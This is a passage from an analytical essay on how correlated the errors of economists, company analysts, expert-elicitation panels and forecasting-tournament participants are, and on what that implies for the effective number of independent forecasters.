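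Zarnowitz's ratios also imply that ρ is lowest for the current quarter. He suggests that individual forecasts contain more independent information about the near future. But some of the differences between forecasts may have come from outdated data. The questionnaire supplied the latest official figures, yet some respondents started from other figures, and Zarnowitz suspects that some were slow to use the monthly unemployment numbers.

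An earlier group had similar results. Between 1947 and 1963, members of the New York Forecasters Club, an organisation of business economists, forecast industrial production 6 and 12 months ahead. Their ratios averaged 1.1 to 1.2, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

### Econometric models and the European survey

The errors of large econometric models were even more correlated than those of individual economists. Clemen and Winkler compared four models, from Wharton Econometrics, Chase Econometrics, Data Resources and the US government's Bureau of Economic Analysis. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, averaging 0.86 for forecasts one quarter ahead and 0.94 for forecasts three quarters ahead. Averaging the four models' forecasts gave a mean squared error 4% to 11% lower than a typical single model's, depending on the variable and the horizon. If the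 models' errors had been independent, the reduction would have been 75%.

Part of the difference from the survey comes from the measure. Clemen and Winkler used the ordinary correlation, and differences in accuracy between forecasters don't lower it. The big forecasting services probably also made fewer careless mistakes than a mixed panel. Zarnowitz notes that the services' staff used judgement to adjust their models' output, and that other forecasters' predictions influenced them.

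The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999, with an average of 58 respondents per round (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*). Diebold and colleagues left it for future work because its period, definition of inflation and timetable differ from those of the US survey. If European forecasters' errors were as correlated as those in the US survey, the 58 respondents would be equivalent to 1.2 to 1.7 independent forecasters.

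The design of both surveys probably adds some private error. Official GDP figures are revised several times, and Clements and colleagues point out that neither questionnaire specifies which release to forecast. Respondents also don't know whether to give the mean of the outcomes they consider possible, the median or the single most likely value. Two economists with identical beliefs can therefore submit different numbers, which lowers ρ.

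### Company analysts

Financial analysts forecast individual companies' earnings, usually per share. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998) showed in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* how to calculate the error correlation ρ from three observable quantities: the number of analysts (N), the dispersion of their forecasts (D), and the squared error of their average forecast (SE).

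The derivation starts with two unknowns, the average variance of an analyst's error, V, and the average covariance between two analysts' errors, C. The covariance measures shared error and the dispersion measures private error (with N − 1 instead of N in its divisor), so:

V = C + D

As before, averaging divides only the private variance by N:

SE = C + D/N

The second equation gives C = SE − D/N. Putting this into the first gives V = SE + (1 − 1/N)D. The error correlation is C/V:

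ρ = (SE − D/N) / [(1 − 1/N)D + SE]

This is the same ratio of average covariance to average variance that Diebold and colleagues estimated for economists.

Suppose ten analysts' forecasts for a company have a standard deviation of 2 cents a share, and their average misses by 5 cents. Then D, the variance of the forecasts, is 4, and SE, the squared error of their average, is 25. The correlation between the analysts' errors, ρ, is (25 − 0.4)/(3.6 + 25) = 0.86, so the ten analysts are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

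If the average had missed by only half a cent, the formula would give a ρ of −0.04. The analysts could have worked the same way in both cases and been luckier in one. D and SE in the derivation are expected values, and one company's result in one year is a very noisy estimate of them.

Researchers can reduce the noise by combining many companies or years, but the result depends on the order of the calculation. Averaging the two values of ρ above gives 0.41. Averaging the squared errors first and then applying the formula gives 0.75, which is closer to how Barron and colleagues define ρ. When dispersion is similar across companies, averaging separate values of ρ always gives a lower figure, so studies that do this tend to make analysts look more independent than they are.

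Shared optimism, by contrast, raises the measured correlation. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that analysts tend to issue optimistic forecasts, and the formula counts this bias as shared error. If 3 cents of the 5-cent miss came from habitual optimism, an investor who knew this could subtract them, which would lower SE from 25 to 4 and ρ from 0.86 to 0.47.

The paper also offers a model of where the correlation comes from. Each analyst combines public information about a company with some private information, and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Precision here means one divided by the variance of the error. If the public information has precision h and each analyst's private information has precision s, then:

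ρ = h / (h + s)

When the public information is four times as precise as each analyst's own, ρ is 0.8. In this model, even unbiased, careful analysts make correlated errors because they all sensibly rely on the same imperfect public information.

Analysts can have substantial private information between them even when ρ is high. With h = 4, s = 1 and 20 analysts, the average forecast has an error variance of 0.16. Someone who could see the public information and all 20 pieces of private information directly would have an error variance of 1/(4 + 20), or 0.04. The average forecast's error variance is about four times as large because every forecast relies on the same public information, so the average gives that information too much weight.

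Barron and colleagues' argument is theoretical, so it doesn't establish a typical ρ for real analysts, and their model suggests that no single value would fit them all. The correlation should be high for a company whose own announcements contain nearly everything anyone knows about it, and lower for one that analysts have to research for themselves.

### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

Forecasts of inflation in 2021 and 2022 are an example of a large shared error. Prices in the United States and many other countries rose much faster than most professional forecasters had expected, and their forecasts stayed too low for several quarters in a row.

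These years fall within Diebold and colleagues' sample, but the published estimates don't cover them separately. By a rough calculation, if every forecast made one quarter ahead had been 4 points too low in eight quarters, that would add 8 × 16/219, or 0.58, to the shared variance. Without that addition, ρ for the whole period since 1968 would be 0.50 instead of 0.58. Within the eight quarters, ρ would be about 0.9 if private error stayed at its usual level, and averaging 40 forecasts would be hardly more accurate than using one.

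It is hard to say whether this was a common shock or a shared bias. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised energy prices, and economists could hardly have predicted that from economic data. But US inflation had already been well above forecasts for most of the previous year. Some of those earlier misses came from disrupted supply chains, which were largely a shock, and some came from an assumption, shared by many forecasters, that the rise in prices would be temporary.

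### Are these correlations mostly common shocks?

The same doubt applies to all the figures for economists, because common shocks alone could make ρ high even if the forecasters reasoned independently.

Much evidence fits this explanation. The largest errors tend to come at recessions and other turning points in the business cycle, according to *Has Macro Forecasting Failed*. For example, forecasters greatly overestimated growth in 1982, when a severe downturn cut short a weak recovery, and underestimated it in the strong years of 1983 and 1984.

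Harvey and Newbold (2000), in *Properties of Macroeconomic Forecast Errors*, found that extreme errors are much more common than a normal distribution would imply. They studied members of the US survey who had made at least 30 forecasts, mostly between 1981 and 1997. The kurtosis of the errors, a measure of how much extreme values dominate, averaged about 6.5 or more for growth and inflation, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

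New surprises also seemed to cause most of the errors in Clemen and Winkler's models. If the same errors had kept recurring, past errors would have helped to predict later ones. Clemen and Winkler calculated 96 correlations between a model's errors and its own errors one to three quarters earlier. Only two were statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly five expected by chance. This test is limited because other information available at the time might still have predicted the errors.

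Other evidence suggests that forecasters share biases. Zarnowitz found that forecasters in the 1970s underestimated inflation by an average of 0.39 percentage points a quarter, or about 1.6 points at an annual rate. This constant bias accounts for roughly a quarter of their squared error on inflation, while their bias on growth accounts for only about 5% of their squared error on growth.

Between 1981 and 1997, Harvey and Newbold's forecasters appear to have overpredicted inflation by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 points, depending on the horizon. Harvey and Newbold call this underprediction, but they define an error as the actual value minus the forecast, and their average errors are negative. Overprediction would also make more sense because inflation fell a long way over the period. If the forecasts were too high, economists forecast too low while inflation was rising and too high while it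 was falling, as they would if they consistently underestimated how fast it changes.

Still, this is close to only two observations, one rise and one fall. Oil shocks could explain much of the rise, and an unexpectedly determined central bank could explain much of the fall. The later bias was small compared with the errors' standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, and accounted for 3% to 17% of the squared error.

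Harvey and Newbold also tested whether the average forecast's errors were correlated from one quarter to the next. In theory, the best possible forecasts one quarter ahead have errors that are uncorrelated with the previous quarter's. The actual errors were correlated for all four variables in the study: inflation, growth, unemployment and short-term interest rates. The survey's timing weakens this as evidence that forecasters could have corrected their errors. Respondents answer around the middle of a quarter, before its growth and inflation figures come out. They don't yet know how wrong their last forecast was, so the same unexpected event can affect two forecasts in a row.

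Some forecasters avoided part of the shared error. In Zarnowitz's data, about a quarter of individuals were more accurate than the group's average over the rounds they answered. The best had root mean squared errors of 0.7 to 0.9 times the group's, so their squared error was 19% to 51% lower. If they did this through skill, at least that much of the group's error was foreseeable.

Luck must explain some of their success, because these were the best of 79 forecasters and some had answered only 12 rounds. Forecasters who did well on one variable tended to do well on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.36, but the variables move together, so one lucky guess about a recession would improve several scores. Zarnowitz knew of no forecaster with a long record of superior accuracy on all variables.

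None of these tests reliably separates shocks from bias. But we can calculate how much of the shared error would have to be unforeseeable for the remaining errors to look nearly independent. The next table shows ρ recalculated after removing part of the shared variance from the one-quarter-ahead estimates.

| Part of the shared variance that comes from shocks | Remaining ρ, growth | Remaining ρ, inflation |
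|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Three quarters | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Nine tenths | 0.29 | 0.12 |

If shocks accounted for three quarters of the shared variance in economists' growth errors, the remaining, avoidable errors would still have a correlation of 0.50. The result for inflation is more sensitive to the share attributed to shocks. If shocks accounted for half of the shared variance, the avoidable errors would have a correlation of 0.41, and if they accounted for nine tenths, those errors would be close to independent. Averaging forecasts does not reduce the error from shocks, so the first row is still the right one for judging how much a larger panel would help.

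## How correlated are experts' errors in structured elicitations?

In structured elicitations, experts' errors typically have a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6. That is lower than most figures for economists, but a panel of 11 is still equivalent to only about two independent experts. The evidence comes from panels of specialists on subjects as different as volcanoes, office rents and the spread of radioactive material.

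### How the classical model works

These panels used the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. An analyst asks every expert for a 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile on two kinds of question. The target questions cover what the client wants to know, and nobody can look up their answers. The seed questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows their answers or will learn them during the study, so the analyst can measure the experts' errors only on these questions.

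*Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts* (Hartley and French, 2021) describes a typical case. After an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010, the UK government wanted to know what would happen if the far larger Laki eruption of 1783–84 recurred. Fourteen specialists estimated, among other things, how high the gases would rise and how long the gaps between major outbursts would be. Their eight seed questions were about facts of the 1783–84 eruption, such as the area its lava covered.

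The analyst then gives each expert two scores, which *Performance of Expert Judgement Methods with Expert Modelling* (van Rooij, 2005) explains in detail. The first is statistical accuracy. If an expert judges uncertainty well, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. The score is the probability that such an expert's results would differ from these shares by chance at least as much as the scored expert's did. With ten seeds, an expert whose four counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1 scores about 0.83. An expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002, because six of the ten true values fell outside the 5th to 95th percentile ranges, which should have contained nine.

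The second score measures how informative the expert's ranges are, and narrower ranges score higher. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight in the combined distribution. In the Laki study, three experts received weights of 53%, 31% and 16%, and the other 11 received none.

Cooke and Goossens (2008) compiled the results of the Delft studies in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*. The collection has grown since then, and most of what is known about error correlation in structured elicitations comes from it.

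### Signs of dependence in 28 panels

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, looked for dependence in 28 Delft panels of 4 to 17 experts. They recorded only whether each expert's median was above or below the true value and calculated the correlation between these signs.

They gave the average correlation for two panels. In one, eight experts estimated how material released into the atmosphere would disperse, for a joint European and American study of nuclear accidents. The sign correlation between pairs of experts averaged 0.55 over 23 seeds and ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. On 10 of the 23 seeds, all eight medians were on the same side of the true value, below it on eight seeds and above it on two. If the experts had overestimated just as often but erred independently, the expected number of such seeds would have been 0.7.

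The other panel consisted of five investment managers who estimated office rents in Dutch cities. Their average sign correlation was 0.32 over 16 seeds.

If the errors are normal and unbiased, these averages correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.76 for the dispersion experts and 0.48 for the managers. The eight dispersion experts would then be equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and the five managers to 1.7. The dispersion experts' errors weren't quite unbiased, since about 65% of their medians were too low. Converting each pair separately before averaging lowers their correlation slightly, to 0.74. Kallen and Cooke used the two panels as illustrations, so these correlations may not be typical.

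They also tested whether the experts in each panel were independent. For each seed, they recorded the pattern of overestimates and underestimates across the panel, such as "all eight too low". They compared how often each pattern occurred with how often independent experts would have produced it, and used simulations to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. They rejected independence at the 5% level in 12 of the 26 panels tested, and said this was weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected.

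The number of seeds explains most of this result. The test rejected independence in none of the 12 panels with 13 or fewer seeds, but in 12 of the 14 panels with 14 or more. This is probably because the test has low power when there are few seeds, meaning that it often misses real dependence, and not because asking experts more questions makes them dependent.

The test is weak because it treats each complete pattern of signs as a separate category, and eight experts can produce 256 patterns. For given rates at which each expert was too high, the test statistic depends only on how often complete patterns repeat. With ten seeds, there are few repeats even if the experts are clearly dependent. Two experts can err on the same side every time without affecting the statistic, as long as the other experts' signs make every pattern unique.

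The office rent data show how much the test can miss. If the five managers had been independent and the seeds unrelated to each other, the managers' average sign correlation would typically have been within about 0.08 of zero, but it was four times that far from zero. The pattern test still gave a p-value of 0.69, even after the analysts had added 15 more true values. However, rents in different cities tend to move together, so the 16 original seeds provided less information than 16 unrelated ones would have.

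That problem could also cause too many rejections. Three of the 12 panels in which the test rejected independence were about dispersion, where one set of physical conditions can affect many answers. The test treats such seeds as separate evidence. The 12 rejections in 26 panels are therefore not a reliable estimate of how common dependence is, though the small panels give no real evidence that experts are independent.

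### A survey of 40 larger panels

Cooke's estimate is the broadest, covering 40 panels that answered 586 seed questions in all. Each panel had at least ten experts, with an average of 17. The average correlation between two experts was 0.39 when measured by the percentile at which the truth fell in each expert's range.

Taken at face value, this gives the following result for a panel of 11, the average size across the 107 panels in the wider collection:

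effective number = 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.39) = 2.2

Even an unlimited number of similar experts would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. The true figure is probably lower, because a percentile correlation of 0.39 can reflect a ρ as high as 0.58 when experts are very overconfident. Overconfidence is common. In the Laki study, 64% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 10%. At a ρ of 0.58, the 11 experts would be equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

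Cooke also calculated that differences between questions accounted for 40% of the variation in these percentiles, and differences between experts for just 8%. If the experts had been independent, questions would have accounted for only about 6%, since the percentiles of some 17 experts would largely have averaged out on each question.

The experts were less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained the true value. Differences between experts explained more of the variation than differences between questions did. This makes sense if how wide a range an expert gives is largely a personal habit. In the Laki study, the best expert's ranges missed three of the eight true values, and the worst expert's missed all eight.

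But part of the difference between medians and ranges is mathematical. Suppose two experts' errors are normal with a ρ of 0.5, and their ranges have the right width. The correlation between the signs of their errors is 0.33, but the correlation between their ranges' hits and misses is only about 0.16. Two experts who err in the same direction often differ in whether their errors are large enough to put the true value outside their ranges. The weaker clustering of hits and misses therefore doesn't show that the experts judged their uncertainty independently.

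Cooke rejected independence for most experts on both measures. In his panel on carbon dioxide emissions, eight of the ten experts differed from chance in how often they erred on the same side as their colleagues, and nine in how often their ranges hit or missed together. But the test for ranges treats an expert's comparisons with nine colleagues as nine separate pieces of evidence, although they all involve the same expert's hit or miss. This makes chance agreement look significant unless hits and misses are equally common.

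Agreement within a panel was no guide to its performance, and whether agreement seemed helpful depended on the score. Panels whose medians were more split between overestimates and underestimates tended to have better statistical accuracy, but their average forecasts tended to have larger relative errors.

### Groups of similar experts

An average correlation can hide a lot of structure in experts' errors. In Van Rooij's example, half the panel are academics and half work in the field, and the experts within each half may share errors with one another.

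Suppose such a panel has five academics and five practitioners, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group and 0.2 between the groups. The average over all pairs is 0.38, close to Cooke's figure, and the ten experts are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones. Ten academics would be equivalent to 1.6, and five academics to 1.5. Replacing five of the ten academics with practitioners therefore helps far more than adding five academics to a panel of five.

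Hartley and French look for groups like these in the experts' answers to the seeds. They treat each expert as a point in a space with one dimension per seed, and use a clustering algorithm to group the points that lie closest together. The 14 Laki experts formed three groups of four, and two experts were in no group. In a study of how invasive carp might affect Lake Erie, ten experts formed groups of six, three and one.

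Each group then has its own shared distribution, from which the model builds the final forecast. This keeps a large group from dominating simply because it has many members. If the five Laki groups counted equally, an expert in a group of one would have a weight of 20% and each member of a group of four would have 5%, compared with 7% each if all experts were weighted equally.

The number of groups is not an effective number of experts, because the distance between two experts' answers, like a panel's dispersion, reflects only private error. The algorithm might therefore treat two accurate, independent experts as duplicates. The groups also aren't necessarily independent of each other, since an error shared by the whole panel doesn't affect any of the distances.

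### Does allowing for dependence improve the forecasts?

If dependence matters in practice, a method that takes it into account might be expected to forecast better. The evidence is mixed.

In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Wilson (2017) examined all the studies then in the Delft database. Correlations between experts were more common than correlations within one expert's judgements, which fits Cooke's finding that the question matters more than the individual. Where experts were correlated with each other, models that accounted for the correlation produced better forecasts.

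Kallen and Cooke had less success when they combined the forecasts in their two example panels with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen amount of dependence. The combined forecasts had statistical accuracy scores of 0.0001 for dispersion and 0.02 for office rents, compared with 0.15 and 0.12 when all experts had equal weights. The copula's ranges were also much narrower. The method used each expert's stated uncertainty without adjustment, so it could not correct overconfidence.

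In *Decoupled Copula Models*, Save (2025) corrected for overconfidence and habitual over- or underestimation. On 47 studies, his method was better calibrated than the classical model, but including the dependence between experts made little difference. He suggests either that the dependence hardly affects the predictions or that there is too little data to estimate it well.

His results are weak evidence that experts are nearly independent. To make the estimates stable, his preferred version modelled dependence only within groups of experts linked by a rank correlation of at least 0.7. For normal errors, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.89, so the model left out most dependence of the size Cooke found. Even including it should be expected to bring little improvement, because no weighting beats a simple average when every pair of experts' errors is equally correlated. In that case, knowing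 ρ changes only how much confidence the forecast deserves.

Hartley and French's results don't establish how correlated experts' errors are. Across 28 studies, their model had better statistical accuracy than the classical model in 20 but gave less informative ranges in 26. Their model also widens the ranges of overconfident experts, and they did not test the effect of clustering separately.

Dependence does affect how many experts are worth keeping. In a weighted average of forecasts, private error shrinks according to the sum of the squared weights:

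variance of the weighted average's error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ) × sum of squared weights]

The squares of the Laki weights (53%, 31% and 16%) sum to 0.40. With a ρ of 0.39, the weighted average has a variance of 0.64σ², compared with 0.43σ² for an equal average of all 14 experts. Dropping 11 experts therefore reduces the variance if the remaining three have an error variance less than about 68% of the panel's average. If errors were independent, it would have to be less than 18%, because averaging more experts reduces variance more when their errors are less correlated.

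This calculation is only a guide, because the classical model combines whole distributions, not just central estimates. This can matter a lot when a few experts are very wrong. In 49 Delft studies that Cooke describes, the average of the experts' medians had a mean relative error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining their distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result reduced this to 3.8 times, and performance weights reduced it to 2.2 times. One expert's extremely high estimate can raise an average without limit, but it can shift the median of the combined distribution only by a limited amount.

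### Why are these correlations lower than the economists'?

The next table converts the main results to approximate values of ρ. The conversions for structured elicitations assume normal errors without bias.

| Panel | Published measure | Approximate ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economists, growth (40 people) | ratio of covariance to variance, 0.80–0.84 | 0.80–0.84 | 1.2 |
| US economists, inflation (40) | ratio of covariance to variance, 0.58–0.65 | 0.58–0.65 | 1.5–1.7 |
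| Atmospheric dispersion (8) | sign correlation, 0.55 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Office rents (5) | sign correlation, 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.7 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions (10) | net agreement of signs, 0.31 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Cooke's 40 panels (17 on average) | percentile correlation, 0.39 | 0.41–0.58 | 1.7–2.3 |

Part of the gap comes from how the correlations were measured. After conversion, the top of the range for Cooke's panels reaches the economists' lowest value for inflation. But the conversion can't remove every difference. Very large shared misses, such as those in the two pandemic quarters, raise the economists' ρ far more than they would raise a sign or percentile correlation. The economists' figures also include constant shared bias, which the other two measures largely leave out.

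The questions also differ. Economists forecast the future, so recessions and oil shocks add shared error that nobody could have avoided. Many seed questions are about past events, like the Laki eruption, so no later event can make an expert's answer wrong. It might therefore be fairer to compare the experts' errors with only the economists' avoidable errors. If shocks caused half of the economists' shared variance, the remaining ρ would be 0.67 for growth and 0.41 for inflation, which would close much of the gap.

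Analysts also tend to put together more varied panels than those in economic surveys, where participants do much more similar work. The Laki experts covered volcanology, meteorology, atmospheric dispersion and chemistry, and came from universities, research institutes and operational bodies. But Cooke points out that scientists on a panel usually have similar training and read the same literature, and often know each other.

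A lower ρ may also reflect larger private errors. Economists routinely forecast growth and inflation, while a specialist in an elicitation may be estimating a quantity for the first time and may get the units or the order of magnitude wrong. The published averages don't show how much of the gap this explains.

I put more weight on the measures and the questions than on any special independence among the experts. The dispersion panel's ρ was about 0.76, close to the economists' values for growth, so a structured procedure alone doesn't prevent highly correlated errors.

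### Do seed questions represent the target questions?

All these correlations were measured on seed questions, but clients care about the target questions. The classical model assumes that experts' performance on the seed questions carries over to the target questions. Van Rooij pointed out in 2005 that the model would lose some of its value if this assumption were false, and recommended testing it with the Delft database.

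Hartley and French argue that if experts share knowledge that makes their errors similar, this should show up in their answers to the seed questions. They add that this holds only if the seed and target questions belong to the same field. For example, experts who share knowledge of rare hamster diseases may not share knowledge of when a bolt in a suspension bridge will break.

The usual test is cross-validation, in which researchers set aside some of the seeds, calculate the experts' weights from the rest and check the resulting forecasts against the seeds they held back. Hartley and French take the extensive literature of such tests as support for using seeds, but the tests show only that performance on some seeds predicts performance on others. Forecasts of the targets are harder to check, because targets often concern rare events or quantities that nobody can ethically measure. The office-rent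 study was an exception because new rents came out a year later, and the analysts could score the managers' forecasts against them.

Even among the seeds of a single study, errors don't always follow a stable pattern. Save tested whether experts' errors were related to the size of the true value. He found a relationship in 85% of the 47 studies when he measured error as the difference between the true value and the median, and in 40% when he used the percentile at which the true value fell. Removing the experts with the clearest relationships, an average of two per study, lowered the second figure to 11%. We should expect some relationship even for good forecasters, because an unusually high true value is more likely to have exceeded everyone's forecast. Still, an analyst can't assume that errors on one set of quantities will look like errors on another.

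The Laki study shows how much seed and target questions can differ. Its seed questions were about historical facts, while one of its target questions concerned the probability that a future eruption would include an episode releasing ten times as much sulphur dioxide as Laki's peak. The experts could have read about the historical facts in the same publications, but none could contain the answer to the target question.

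This difference could raise or lower ρ. Suppose the shared and private variances on the seeds are both 2, so that ρ is 0.5. If the targets concern the future and unforeseeable events add another 2 to the shared variance, ρ rises to 0.67. If the experts instead have to guess more on the targets, and each expert's private variance doubles to 4, ρ falls to 0.33. The average forecast of a large panel would be much less accurate in the first case and only slightly less accurate in the second.

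## How correlated are the errors of intelligence analysts and tournament forecasters?

Published results imply an error correlation of very roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for people who compete in forecasting tournaments. There seems to be no published estimate for working intelligence analysts. Both groups mostly give probabilities for events that will either happen or not, so even excellent forecasters make errors, and they tend to make them together. For example, a forecast of a 20% chance of a ceasefire before June can't exactly match either outcome.

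### Why perfect forecasters have correlated errors

Tournaments usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Some tournaments also add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score.

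Suppose two people forecast many events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and both always say 70%. Nobody could do better without knowing the future. Both are 0.3 too low when an event happens and 0.7 too high when it doesn't. Their errors are identical, so ρ is 1. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and averaging in more identical forecasts would not lower it.

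As with the intensive-care physicians discussed earlier, the two forecasters' shared error comes only from chance in the outcome, so a ρ of 1 doesn't mean they copied each other or made the same mistake.

Forecasters can even have entirely separate information and still err together. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, describe a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who has seen neither toss should say 25%. Someone who has seen one of them should say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. Now suppose that A sees only the first toss and B only the second:

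| Tosses | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. Each person's errors have a variance of 0.125, and their covariance is 0.0625, so ρ is 0.5. A and B share no information and reason perfectly, but their errors are still correlated because each is missing a toss that matters, so both are partly surprised when two heads come up.

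The simple average also discards some of what the forecasters know. After two heads, the average is 50%, even though A's and B's information together shows for certain that the event has happened. The effective number measures only how well a simple average can do, and combining the forecasters' information might do much better.

### How the bias–information–noise model works

Most of the evidence on geopolitical forecasting comes from four tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran between 2011 and 2015. The tournaments included more than 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts, according to Satopää's slides *Bias, Information, Noise* (2023). Five university research groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project won.

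Satopää, Salikhov and their co-authors Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers used the project's data to ask why some forecasters were more accurate than others. Their model gives each event a hidden number, the sum of all past and future signals for or against it. The event happens if the sum is positive. The sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean determines how often events happen. With a mean of −0.84, for example, about 20% happen.

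Each forecaster sees some of the signals, misreads others and forms an interpretation, which is an estimate of the hidden sum. Three quantities describe it:

- Bias is the average interpretation minus the average hidden sum. In the coin game, someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased, and says 36% before any toss.
- Information, written γ, is the covariance between the interpretation and the hidden sum. It runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing about the particular event to 1 for someone who knows everything.
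- Noise, written δ, is the rest of the interpretation's variance, which has nothing to do with the outcome. A forecaster who relies on an unrelated coin toss is adding noise.

The last step turns the interpretation into a probability:

forecast = Φ(interpretation / √(1 − γ))

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula treats the interpretation as free of bias and noise because the model assumes forecasters are unaware of either. Without an assumption like this, the forecasts alone would not be enough to separate bias, noise and information. Someone who knew about their bias and noise would correct for them, and their forecast would look like that of an unbiased person with less information.

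In this model, forecasters can share noise. If a hundred people read the same misleading news story, the resulting noise is common to all of them. The model therefore includes c, the covariance between two forecasters' interpretations, which can come from shared information or shared noise. Satopää and colleagues included c to make the model complete, but their main results cover only bias, information and noise.

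### What the Good Judgment Project's data imply

The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial on probability and some to teams whose members could debate each other's forecasts online. At the end of each year, it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year.

Satopää and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions that had been open for at most 180 days, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. They reworded questions where necessary so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The next table describes forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. Each comparison covered 140 questions. The last two rows follow from the model's equations and the fitted values above them, rather than being published estimates, and apply to large groups.

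| | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Information (γ) | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Noise (δ) | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Derived ρ, lowest possible | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Derived ρ, same information but independent noise | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

About 20% of the possible changes happened. Someone who always said 20% would have scored about 0.16, better than the untrained individuals did. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but the comparison shows how much noise and bias hurt accuracy. The bias was shared, since the untrained forecasters as a group expected too much change.

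To see where the derived correlations come from, it is easiest to start with the hidden scale. A forecaster's error there is the interpretation minus the hidden sum. Its variance is (γ + δ) + 1 − 2γ, or 1 − γ + δ. The covariance between two forecasters' errors is c + 1 − 2γ. So:

error correlation on the hidden scale = (1 − 2γ + c) / (1 − γ + δ)

Satopää and colleagues tested their method on simulated forecasters with assumed, not estimated, values of γ = 0.20, δ = 1.00 and c = 0.05. With these values, the judgement correlation between two forecasters' interpretations is 0.05/1.20, or 0.04, which is again far below their error correlation of 0.65/1.80, or 0.36.

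In a large group, c must be at least γ², because everyone's interpretation depends partly on the same hidden sum. If c were exactly γ², the forecasters would have nothing else in common, and averaging enough of their interpretations would reveal the hidden sum, and so the answer to every question, a month early. That is hard to believe, so the true correlations are probably above the lowest possible values in the table.

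The last row assumes that everyone has the same information and that all noise is independent, which makes c equal to γ. The actual c could be higher, because noise can be shared too. Independent noise is especially doubtful for the teams and the superforecasters, who could see each other's forecasts.

For untrained individuals, these two assumptions give correlations of 0.27 and 0.40 on the hidden scale, compared with 0.60 and 0.66 for the errors that the Brier score measures. The Brier score correlations are higher partly because the Brier score includes bias. The probability scale also compresses noise, since even an extreme interpretation can't push a forecast below 0% or above 100%, while the outcome is still either 0 or 1.

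At a ρ of 0.6 to 0.8, even an unlimited number of forecasters is equivalent to only 1.25 to 1.7 independent ones, which is close to the range for economists. This also applies to superforecasters, even though their Brier score was less than half that of untrained individuals. Their forecasts had more information and much less noise, and when there is less noise, forecasters tend to share a larger proportion of the error that remains.

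These derived values are rough. The fitted model implies Brier scores of about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.13 for the three groups, each around 0.05 worse than the actual score. The model also gives every forecaster in a group the same bias, information and noise.

Satopää and colleagues assumed that anyone who didn't update a forecast still believed it. Some of the forecasts 30 days before the deadline must have been weeks old, and forecasters who had stopped paying attention would add private error. Outdated forecasts probably lower ρ, as outdated data may have done for economists in the 1970s.

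### Better forecasters can be more alike

Satopää and colleagues found that reducing noise was the most consistent reason for better accuracy across all the comparisons. In the comparison of untrained individuals with superforecasters, they attributed 23.5 percentage points of the fall in the expected Brier score to less noise, 15 to less bias and 8.1 to more information.

Training had the simplest effect. Among people who worked alone, it cut noise from 0.91 to 0.70 but left information at 0.34 and bias almost unchanged. This resembles the earlier example in which training reduced only private error and so raised ρ. If c stayed at 0.2, for example, the correlation on the hidden scale would rise from 0.33 to 0.38.

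Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. That suggests much of the noise is private to each forecaster, as assumed in the last row of the table. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information.

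Tournaments may also create some shared error. About ten days before the answer was known, the superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams, because they gave too little chance to late changes. Satopää and colleagues suspect they did this because they wanted to finish first, which fits the timing, but say they can't be sure. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance can report 0.5% instead. If the event doesn't happen, which is likely, the squared error falls from 0.0025 to 0.000025. A forecaster who only cares about winning may accept the small risk of a large penalty. If many top forecasters reason this way, they will all be badly wrong when such an event happens.

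### How much information do forecasters share?

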